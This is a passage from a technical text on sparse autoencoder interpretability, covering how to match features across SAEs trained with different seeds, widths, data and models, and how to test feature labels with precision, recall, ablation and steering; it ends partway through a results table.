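A label applies to one feature in one SAE. In the *ConceptViz* demonstration, feature 983 on layer 4 responded to the word "plant", but feature 983 in another SAE for the same layer could respond to something unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains that renumbering an SAE's features leaves every reconstruction unchanged, as long as each feature keeps its encoder weights and decoder direction. Training therefore does not favor any numbering, and a feature's number depends on the random starting weights.

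Feature numbers carry over from one SAE to another only when the second is trained starting from the first's weights, as with the base and chat versions in Gemma Scope 2. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to check a finding in a second SAE must first look for the matching feature, which may not exist.

### Measuring similarity and pairing features

The most common measure of similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions:

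$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors equals 1 when both features add the same direction to the reconstruction. The calculation needs only the weights, but both SAEs must decompose activations from the same space. Some researchers also compare the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires.

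Another method is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the two features' strengths. This works even if the SAEs belong to language models with different numbers of dimensions. It takes more computation, and the result depends on the text. A rare feature may fire so few times in the sample that its correlation is mostly due to chance.

For close matches, decoder cosine similarity and activation similarity usually agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared the two measures on two GPT-2 SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Among feature pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity.

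The next step is to decide which feature goes with which. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in A with its most similar feature in B. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and B2 is left out. One-to-one matching uses each feature at most once and maximises the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds such a matching efficiently. It pairs A1 with B2 (0.8), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.3), for a total of 1.95. Keeping A1 with B1 would leave A2 with a similarity of 0.2 and lower the total to 1.4.

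With a threshold of 0.7, both methods match two of the three features, but they give A1 different partners. A stricter rule accepts a pair only if neither feature has any other candidate above the threshold. It accepts no pairs here, because A1 and B1 each have two candidates.

In real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching has little effect on the overall share of matched features. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same similarity score under both methods. The choice matters more when transferring a label or an experiment from one particular feature to its partner.

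The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given direction. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, based on exploratory analysis.

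### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of features were shared. The share was 30% for a pair of SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Increasing the width or L0 lowered the share, and training for longer raised it.

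Some features without a close match in the other SAE are still interpretable. One had a label about definite articles in legal language, with a detection score of 0.91. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight, so a single SAE misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

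In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share averaged about 75%. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

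The unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction or to the language model's predictions. They fire on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so only about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical token are unstable. Removing a set of unstable features did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words, so the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

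More training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE matters more, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
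| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct activations the worst. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the second TopK SAE, with about a third as many unstable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable across seeds, although some still got high interpretability scores. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a failure that automatic labelling misses.

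The finding that stable features matter most can be reconciled with *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, in which few of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 recurred across seeds. The features that jointly reconstruct massive activations make up only about 1% of an SAE, so a random sample contains few of them. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation. Removing the first principal component before training raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but the share for whole SAEs stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations thus explain why the most important features are unstable, but not why so many others depend on the seed.

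### Different training text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was good early. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.993 at 5 million tokens and 0.995 at 500 million. This measure understates the difference, but the features themselves clearly took longer to settle:

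| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A feature has the "same partner" when matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both pick the same feature in the reference SAE. A strict match also needs both cosines to exceed 0.7. The first condition alone can pair features with unrelated labels. In one such pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small run had a label about medical topics, and its partner had one about mathematical expressions and code.

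The high "same partner" figures may also be partly due to shared initial weights. In two of the three example pairs, both features have the same number, such as 2782. That would be very unlikely with independent seeds and more than 16,000 features, so the runs probably started from the same weights. Features that barely changed during training would then still match the features with the same number in the other run.

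It is also unclear whether the small runs lacked data or training time. Ghosh and colleagues write that the number of training steps was fixed across budgets, but that each selected activation was used once. These descriptions seem to conflict, because five million activations fill only about 2,400 batches of 2,048, compared with 244,000 for the full run. Either way, an SAE that reconstructs well after a short run may still have features that would change with further training.

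The subject matter of the training text also affects how many features match. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, some of which had no datasets in common. Depending on the pair of collections, 26–59% of features had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%, so they depend much more on the choice of text than SAE features do. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match.

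### Different widths

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by moving features between them, a method they call stitching. They add one feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now contains it twice, so they swap the feature with its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it. In GPT-2, features from the larger SAE tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

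Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these unmatched features fires on "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher when the "make sure" feature was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information, rather than representing all of it with broader features.

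To test whether a large SAE's features are basic units, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

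They conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that large ones contain compound features, so no width gives a definitive list of features. The evidence for compounds is weaker, because the simpler parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the remaining 45%.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, any shorter list that fits the activations exactly needs at least $2K$ directions for some inputs. An SAE with too few features to cover every atom should then learn the most common ones, and a larger SAE should keep those and add rarer ones.

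The test covered SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching by activation correlation instead of decoder cosine similarity gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger SAE is missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues asked how much of a smaller SAE survives in larger ones. The surviving 70% is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest SAE. Both results are consistent with a common core of features, to which each larger SAE adds many more.

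Peng and colleagues also found that a broad feature can cover fewer cases as SAE width increases, then recover at larger widths. A feature for the prefix "a" responded to 96% of the "ab" cases at a width of 512, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs a higher L0, so a tight limit on the number of active features probably caused it.

An embedding model represents a whole text with one vector instead of one per token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Their figures are only indirect evidence about suites such as Gemma Scope until someone runs that test.

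### Different layers and language models

Researchers can use decoder cosines to compare SAEs on neighbouring layers, because those layers share a residual stream. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. Matches between layers are harder to interpret in the original Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection began with the same seed. Some of the similarity that earlier researchers found between layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

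Decoder cosines usually have no meaning between language models, since the dimensions of one model don't correspond to those of another. Peng and colleagues instead correlated feature activations on the same texts. Of the 131,072 features in the largest SAE for one embedding model, about 11,000 (8%) had a match in the other model at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) did at 0.5. The matches include narrow features, such as those for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. With ordinary language models, a researcher must also handle the different ways models split text into tokens, for example by taking each feature's highest activation on every word.

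*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared whole collections of features. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it found that the spaces these features span are similar even across language models. Two models could have similar spaces without having the same individual features, so the result doesn't show which feature in the second model matches a given feature in the first.

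A crosscoder avoids the search for matching features, but the features it learns still depend on the seed. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, and only 3–4% of the 50 most important features were shared between seeds. Removing the first principal component from both inputs raised the shared fraction to 83–93%. Anyone using a crosscoder to compare models should therefore train it with more than one seed.

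### Concepts spread over several features

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold.

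An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the manifold, and their activation strengths determine the position on it. In tiling, each feature covers a different part of the manifold. Real SAEs mostly fall between the two, with many overlapping features that together represent the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

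Two SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features even when both are equally good. Suppose a model represents the hue of a colour as a point on a circle. Because feature strengths can't be negative, an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. One SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets reconstruct every hue perfectly, with the same number of active features on average. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, too low for any of the features to count as shared.

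Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features did not recur across SAEs, but the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for those in another. To test the explanation, they built artificial data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the concepts in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared under nearly every seed, while those in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time.

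The space in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, with about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of the model's 768. Any two spaces that large overlap a lot, so some of the agreement is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

For concepts like these, it makes more sense to match groups of features than individual ones. Bhalla and colleagues search for groups by checking which features fire together more or less often than chance would predict. Features that tile a curve fire together less often, because each covers a different stretch of it. Similarity between decoder directions was not always enough to find the groups.

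### When matched features have different effects

When two features add the same direction but fire on different tokens, ablating one doesn't have the same effect as ablating the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features have similar ablation effects in two vision models, which process image patches much as language models process tokens. Li matched features between autoencoders trained with different seeds using the Hungarian algorithm, ablated each feature and its partner separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

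In the three settings he tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. When he shuffled the partners among trained features, no pair passed. In these settings, a high cosine was necessary but not sufficient. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, 59%, 79% and 89% passed.

A formula for the layer where the ablation takes place shows why. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative error is

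$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose the decoder cosine is 0.7 and both features fire on the same tokens with the same strengths. The error is then 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25, and the best possible ratio lowers it only to 0.51. A pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87 to pass at this layer, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is too low for anyone who expects a partner to have the same effect.

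Predictions of the result at the model's output based on this error were wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for predictions based only on encoder and decoder cosines. The error-based rule needs no calculation past the edited layer, so it is a practical check for language models too, although nobody has shown that it predicts their outputs as well.

Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with several features from the other SAE. For pairs with a low cosine, this hardly ever worked, even with a weighted sum of every feature in the other SAE. So two SAEs may span similar spaces without allowing the same interventions.

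### Is there a single correct set of features?

Paulo and Belrose think the seed results count against many researchers' hope that a sufficiently wide SAE would list the features a model really uses. They regard an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activations. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width that suits the task. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Position* that consistency between runs is achievable and should be a priority, and they report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models.

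Some of this disagreement comes from using different measures. The 0.80 is an average similarity between matched features, while Paulo and Belrose count the features whose similarity is above a threshold. If 60% of features match with a similarity of 0.98 and the rest with 0.5, the average is 0.79 but only 60% count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowers the share of stable features for every design but doesn't change the designs' ranking. Weighting features by how often they fire raises the apparent agreement, because unstable features tend to fire rarely.

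The rest of the disagreement is about assumptions. Peng and colleagues' proof of uniqueness requires that activations be exact sums of atoms and that every combination of atoms occur, whereas real SAEs leave some of the variance unexplained and many combinations of concepts never occur in text. Their guarantee for smaller SAEs is also weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, quadrupling the width only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered, though their simulations recovered far more. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features, but they assume the two points in dispute, that there is one best set of features and that training finds it.

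Agreement between runs does not show that a feature represents a single concept. If L0 is too low, autoencoders trained from different seeds may all learn the same mixture of two concepts.

The evidence best supports a position between the view that SAEs find one complete list of features and the view that they divide up activations arbitrarily. Many common features recur across seeds, widths and training texts, which would be hard to explain if the division were arbitrary. But many rare features differ between training runs, and features for concepts that lie on curves may too. No experiment has shown that the recurring features belong to one complete list.

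### Reporting a match

A statement that two SAEs "share 60% of their features" is hard to interpret without the matching method, because the result depends so much on it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers: the average of each feature's highest cosine, the share of features whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also pass a strict test on encoder and decoder. In the three-by-three example, the first two are 0.68 and 67%. The paper ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts opposite directions as a match. Keeping the sign is safer, because a feature that adds a direction does the reverse of one that subtracts it.

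A useful report includes these details:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| The two SAEs | Everything that differs between them, including seed, width, L0, training text, layer and language model |
| Similarity | Decoder cosine, encoder cosine or activation correlation, with the text used for any correlation |
| Pairing | Nearest neighbour or one-to-one |
| Threshold | The main value, with results at one lower and one higher value |
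| Direction | Which SAE's features the percentage refers to, and whether it excludes dead features |
| Frequency | Shares for rare and common features separately |
| Baseline | The same calculation with shuffled partners or an SAE with random directions |

For a single feature, the next-best candidate is also worth reporting, as in this invented example: "Feature 983 matches feature 12,040 in an SAE that differs only in seed. The decoder cosine is 0.93, the encoder cosine is 0.86, and the correlation is 0.90 on a million tokens of web text. The next-best candidate has a cosine of 0.31." If the next-best candidate had a cosine of 0.88 instead, the feature might have split in the second SAE, and the researcher should examine both candidates. If no candidate passes the threshold, the report should give the highest cosine and not conclude that the concept is absent, since several features may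 represent it together.

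## Testing whether a feature means and does what its label says

A feature that recurs in a second SAE may still be mislabeled. "This feature represents legal text" can mean that the feature fires only on legal text, that it fires whenever legal text is present, or that the language model uses the feature. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Precision and recall

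Suppose that 10,000 of a million tokens belong to legal text. The feature fires on 5,000 tokens, and 4,500 of those are legal:

| | Legal | Not legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Feature is silent | 5,500 | 989,500 | 995,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 4,500/5,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of legal tokens on which the feature fires, here 4,500/10,000, or 45%. A page of top examples gives some idea of precision, but overstates it, and gives no idea of recall. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a feature that never fires would be right on about 99.0% of tokens, and this one is right on about 99.4%.

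To estimate precision, a researcher can label 200 random tokens on which the feature fires. To estimate recall, they need 200 legal tokens found without using the feature, for example in contracts and court rulings. With independent samples of this size, the 95% intervals are about 85–93% for precision and 38–52% for recall.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If legal text were ten times rarer and the feature behaved the same way, the feature would fire on 450 legal tokens and about 505 others, so precision would drop to 47% while recall stayed at 45%. A feature can therefore have high precision on a test set that is half legal text but produce mostly false alarms on ordinary web pages.

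### Near misses and paraphrases

Fresh random text contains few hard cases, so researchers also write some. They test precision with near misses, which have the surface signs of a concept without the concept. For a feature labeled "legal language", a near miss could be a sentence about a tennis court. They test recall with paraphrases, which keep the concept but change the wording, such as a contract clause rewritten in plain English.

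Ma and colleagues used both on the candidate reasoning features they had already tested with telltale words. The 45–90% of candidates that responded to those words include some that responded only weakly. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, 23–66% of candidates showed a large effect (a Cohen's $d$ of at least 0.8).

They then took up to 20 of the remaining candidates from each combination, 248 in all. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote near misses (ordinary text containing the pattern) and paraphrases of the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. A near miss counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its highest strength on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that strength. The search ran for up to ten rounds.

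None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini reported high confidence that 236 of them tracked something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This is good evidence against the label "reasoning", but it doesn't show how often the features fail to match that label. With ten rounds of feedback, a search can probably find a few counterexamples for any feature whose precision and recall are below 100%. Running the same search on a trusted feature, such as the one for Arabic script, would show how demanding the test is. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

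### Feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues measured something close to recall for thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten similar passages, and they defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these that activate it. Adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general.

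They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less on ten passages about 15% of the time, but chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

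The fault might instead lie with the new passages, so the researchers rated some of them without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven designs from SAEBench, including Matryoshka, and tended to rise with L0. Feature absorption would produce this pattern. These averages are probably too high for SAEs as a whole, because the study left out rare features and those that need a long context, which made up 79% of the sample in the million-feature SAEs.

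High sensitivity doesn't guarantee high recall for the concept a researcher has in mind. A feature that fires only on copyright notices could have a sensitivity of 1 because every similar passage would also be a copyright notice. Its recall for legal text would still be very low.

### Ablation and the error term

To find out whether the model uses a feature, a researcher changes the feature's strength and measures what happens to the output. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction complicates this. The error term is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

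$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Suppose the language model's loss is 2.50 with the real activation, 2.70 with the full reconstruction, and 2.72 with the reconstruction minus one feature. Comparing 2.72 with 2.50 suggests that the feature is worth 0.22, but 0.20 of that comes from losing the error term. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes an edit that avoids this by adding $\mathbf{e}$ back. If $f_i'$ is the feature's new strength, the edited activation is then

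$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Ablation sets $f_i'$ to zero, and everything else in the activation stays as it was.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) shows that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. The error term is therefore more than random noise, and it may contain part of the concept being tested. If it does, an ablation that preserves the error leaves that part in place, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept.

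*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two further reasons why ablation can understate a feature's role. Other features may represent the same concept, and the model may recover the information from other tokens. Ablating a group of related features at every token reduces both problems.

Guo and colleagues compared setting a feature to zero with setting it to its average strength on the task. They left the first token unedited, which avoids the massive activations that often appear there. If a maths feature has nearly the same strength on every maths problem, replacing it with the average changes very little, while setting it to zero removes it completely. Setting a feature to zero therefore tests whether it matters at all, while using the average tests whether differences in its strength between prompts matter.

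### Controls for an ablation

Removing any large vector from the activations can do damage, so an ablation needs controls. Suitable ones are random vectors of the same length and other features that fire about as strongly and often.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examined features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. Ablating nine of them together, with the error term preserved, cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The drop varied a lot across SAE designs and tasks, and the smallest was 4.3 percentage points.

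If ablating a set of features hurts a task more than ablating random ones, the model needs those features for the task, but they may not be specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter most for each of six tasks in five language models. Ablating these components usually did more damage than ablating random ones. But with one of their two selection methods, ablating the components chosen for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those chosen for other tasks. Single neurons were much more task-specific. The same check can be applied to features by ablating the legal feature on news stories and ablating features for other subjects on contracts.

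*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how specific an ablation's effect is by dividing the drop in the target concept's output by the average change in all the others. It tests this ratio on a small artificial model with known concepts. If the target falls by 0.30 and the others move by 0.02, the ratio is 15. A ratio near 1 means the ablation does only general damage. The paper's first steering code mistakenly always pushed features in the positive direction, even when a feature's best match with the concept was negative.

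An ablation may show no effect because the test is too insensitive. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks for this using edits whose results are known in advance, such as deleting the only emotional word from a sentence. If the model's output doesn't change in the expected direction, the measurement needs to be fixed before it is used to draw conclusions about features.

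### Steering at several strengths

Ablating a feature tests what happens without it, while steering tests what the feature can produce. The result of steering depends on its strength, and steering too strongly stops the model from working properly.

Conmy and Nanda, in a 2024 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, steered GPT-2 XL with a feature for anger at many strengths and plotted success against damage. Success was the share of continuations containing words from an angry vocabulary, and damage was the model's loss on ordinary text while steered. At the same level of damage, the feature produced angry text more often than an older steering vector made from the prompts "Anger" and "Calm". The word list was crude, and missed a continuation that began by calling someone a fool. In a similar attempt with weddings, features that the researchers picked because they looked relevant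 did not steer as well as the original vector.

Steering a feature at one strength is rarely enough to confirm its label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They scaled the feature's direction to length one and added different multiples of it to the residual stream, which had an average length of about 1,577, while the model answered questions about its identity.

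| Multiple of the direction | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The disclaimers disappeared when the feature was steered to either −1,000 or +500. At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, positive steering should not remove them. Someone who tested only −1,000 would have missed this and accepted the label.

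Much of the text at a steering strength of +500 was poor, though. The answers passed a standard check for repeated words and very short answers, but only 12 of the 96 passed a stricter check that required varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequences, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering a feature of Gemma 2 2B damaged the text less. Moderate negative steering reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, and nearly 90% of these answers passed the stricter check. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, partly because the text broke down at the strengths where one might have appeared.

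The reasoning study also included a small steering test, with only one strength and no random control. Ma and colleagues added three features of Gemma 3 12B at twice their highest natural strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The lowest score is well below that, which suggests that the steering damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Ma and colleagues do not treat steering results as a reliable sign of what a feature represents, and these results are weak evidence either way.

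### Activations outside their normal range

An edit can produce an activation that the model never computes on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both original points are on the disc's edge, but the result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

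Some shifts are harmless because they have no effect on later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. In one constructed example, the edited network gives the answer the researcher expected, but through a mechanism it never uses without the edit. A successful steering test could be misleading in the same way. Keeping a feature's strength within the range found on real text reduces this risk but, as the disc example shows, doesn't remove it.

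Comparing a feature with random directions helps separate the feature's effect from the effect of making a large edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together, and in 7 of 72 texts the model wrote recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in place of content. They then tried 50 random directions, scaled to change the activations' length and angle about as much as suppressing the features had. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 of these texts. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 texts.

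The random directions also did damage, cutting the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, but it was a different kind of damage from that done by the three features. The test for codes seems to be modelled on what those features had produced, which biases it towards finding codes in their output, and most of the seven cases came from a single recipe prompt. The result is still a good argument for checking what goes wrong as well as how much.

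### Do features that predict errors also cause them?

Two audits from 2026 tested whether features that are active when a model makes mistakes are responsible for those mistakes.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) tested GPT-2 on 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. GPT-2 got 79.7% right. The researchers compared the average strengths of 24,576 features on layer 8 over the last three tokens of each prompt. Feature 17,491 best separated failures from successes, with a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93. Its label on Neuronpedia was "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts".

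None of the 300 sentences had anything to do with cryptography. The object was "the keys" in 45 of them, and the feature was almost inactive on the other 255. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" and on 19 of the others. On these prompts, the feature therefore detected the word "keys" with very high precision and recall, but its label was wrong every time.

Ablating the feature did not help. Accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is a change from three correct answers to two. The feature also wasn't needed for prediction. A classifier using the raw residual stream separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.929, and one using the top 100 features reached 0.927. (AUC is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success, so guessing gives 0.5.)

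When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of sentences with five seeds, including the original one, the failure rate on "keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. Feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five sets. The change in ranking is less of a concern because the features that replaced it were all in the original top five, with $d$ values between 2.78 and 2.90. But it shows that the ablation was incomplete, since it removed one feature and left several near-equivalents in place. The audit rules out the simplest explanation, that this feature alone causes the failures, but the whole group might still contribute to them.

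*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger audit. It used Gemma 3 1B and 4B, Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and eight multiple-choice datasets, with three prompt formats and several answer orders. Classifiers using features from the last token of the prompt predicted the models' wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.715.

Before running causal tests, the researchers removed features that might be tracking something incidental. They gave each feature four scores, for its dependence on the answer's letter, the prompt format, the order of answers, and the topic or wording, and removed any feature that ranked in the top 20% on any score. This filter is strict because it uses ranks, so if the four scores were independent, 59% of features would fail in a single setting, however little they depended on these properties. After this and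 other requirements, 2,205 of 81,304 candidates remained. The researchers took the 300 most predictive, then kept 55, mostly because their decoder directions pointed clearly towards right or wrong answers.

They edited one feature at a time on up to ten test prompts per setting. Each feature was set to zero, set to its average, or raised by one, two or four standard deviations. The main measure was the margin, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one. These are the results for edits to the question or the answer options:

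| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 41,280 | 28,545 |
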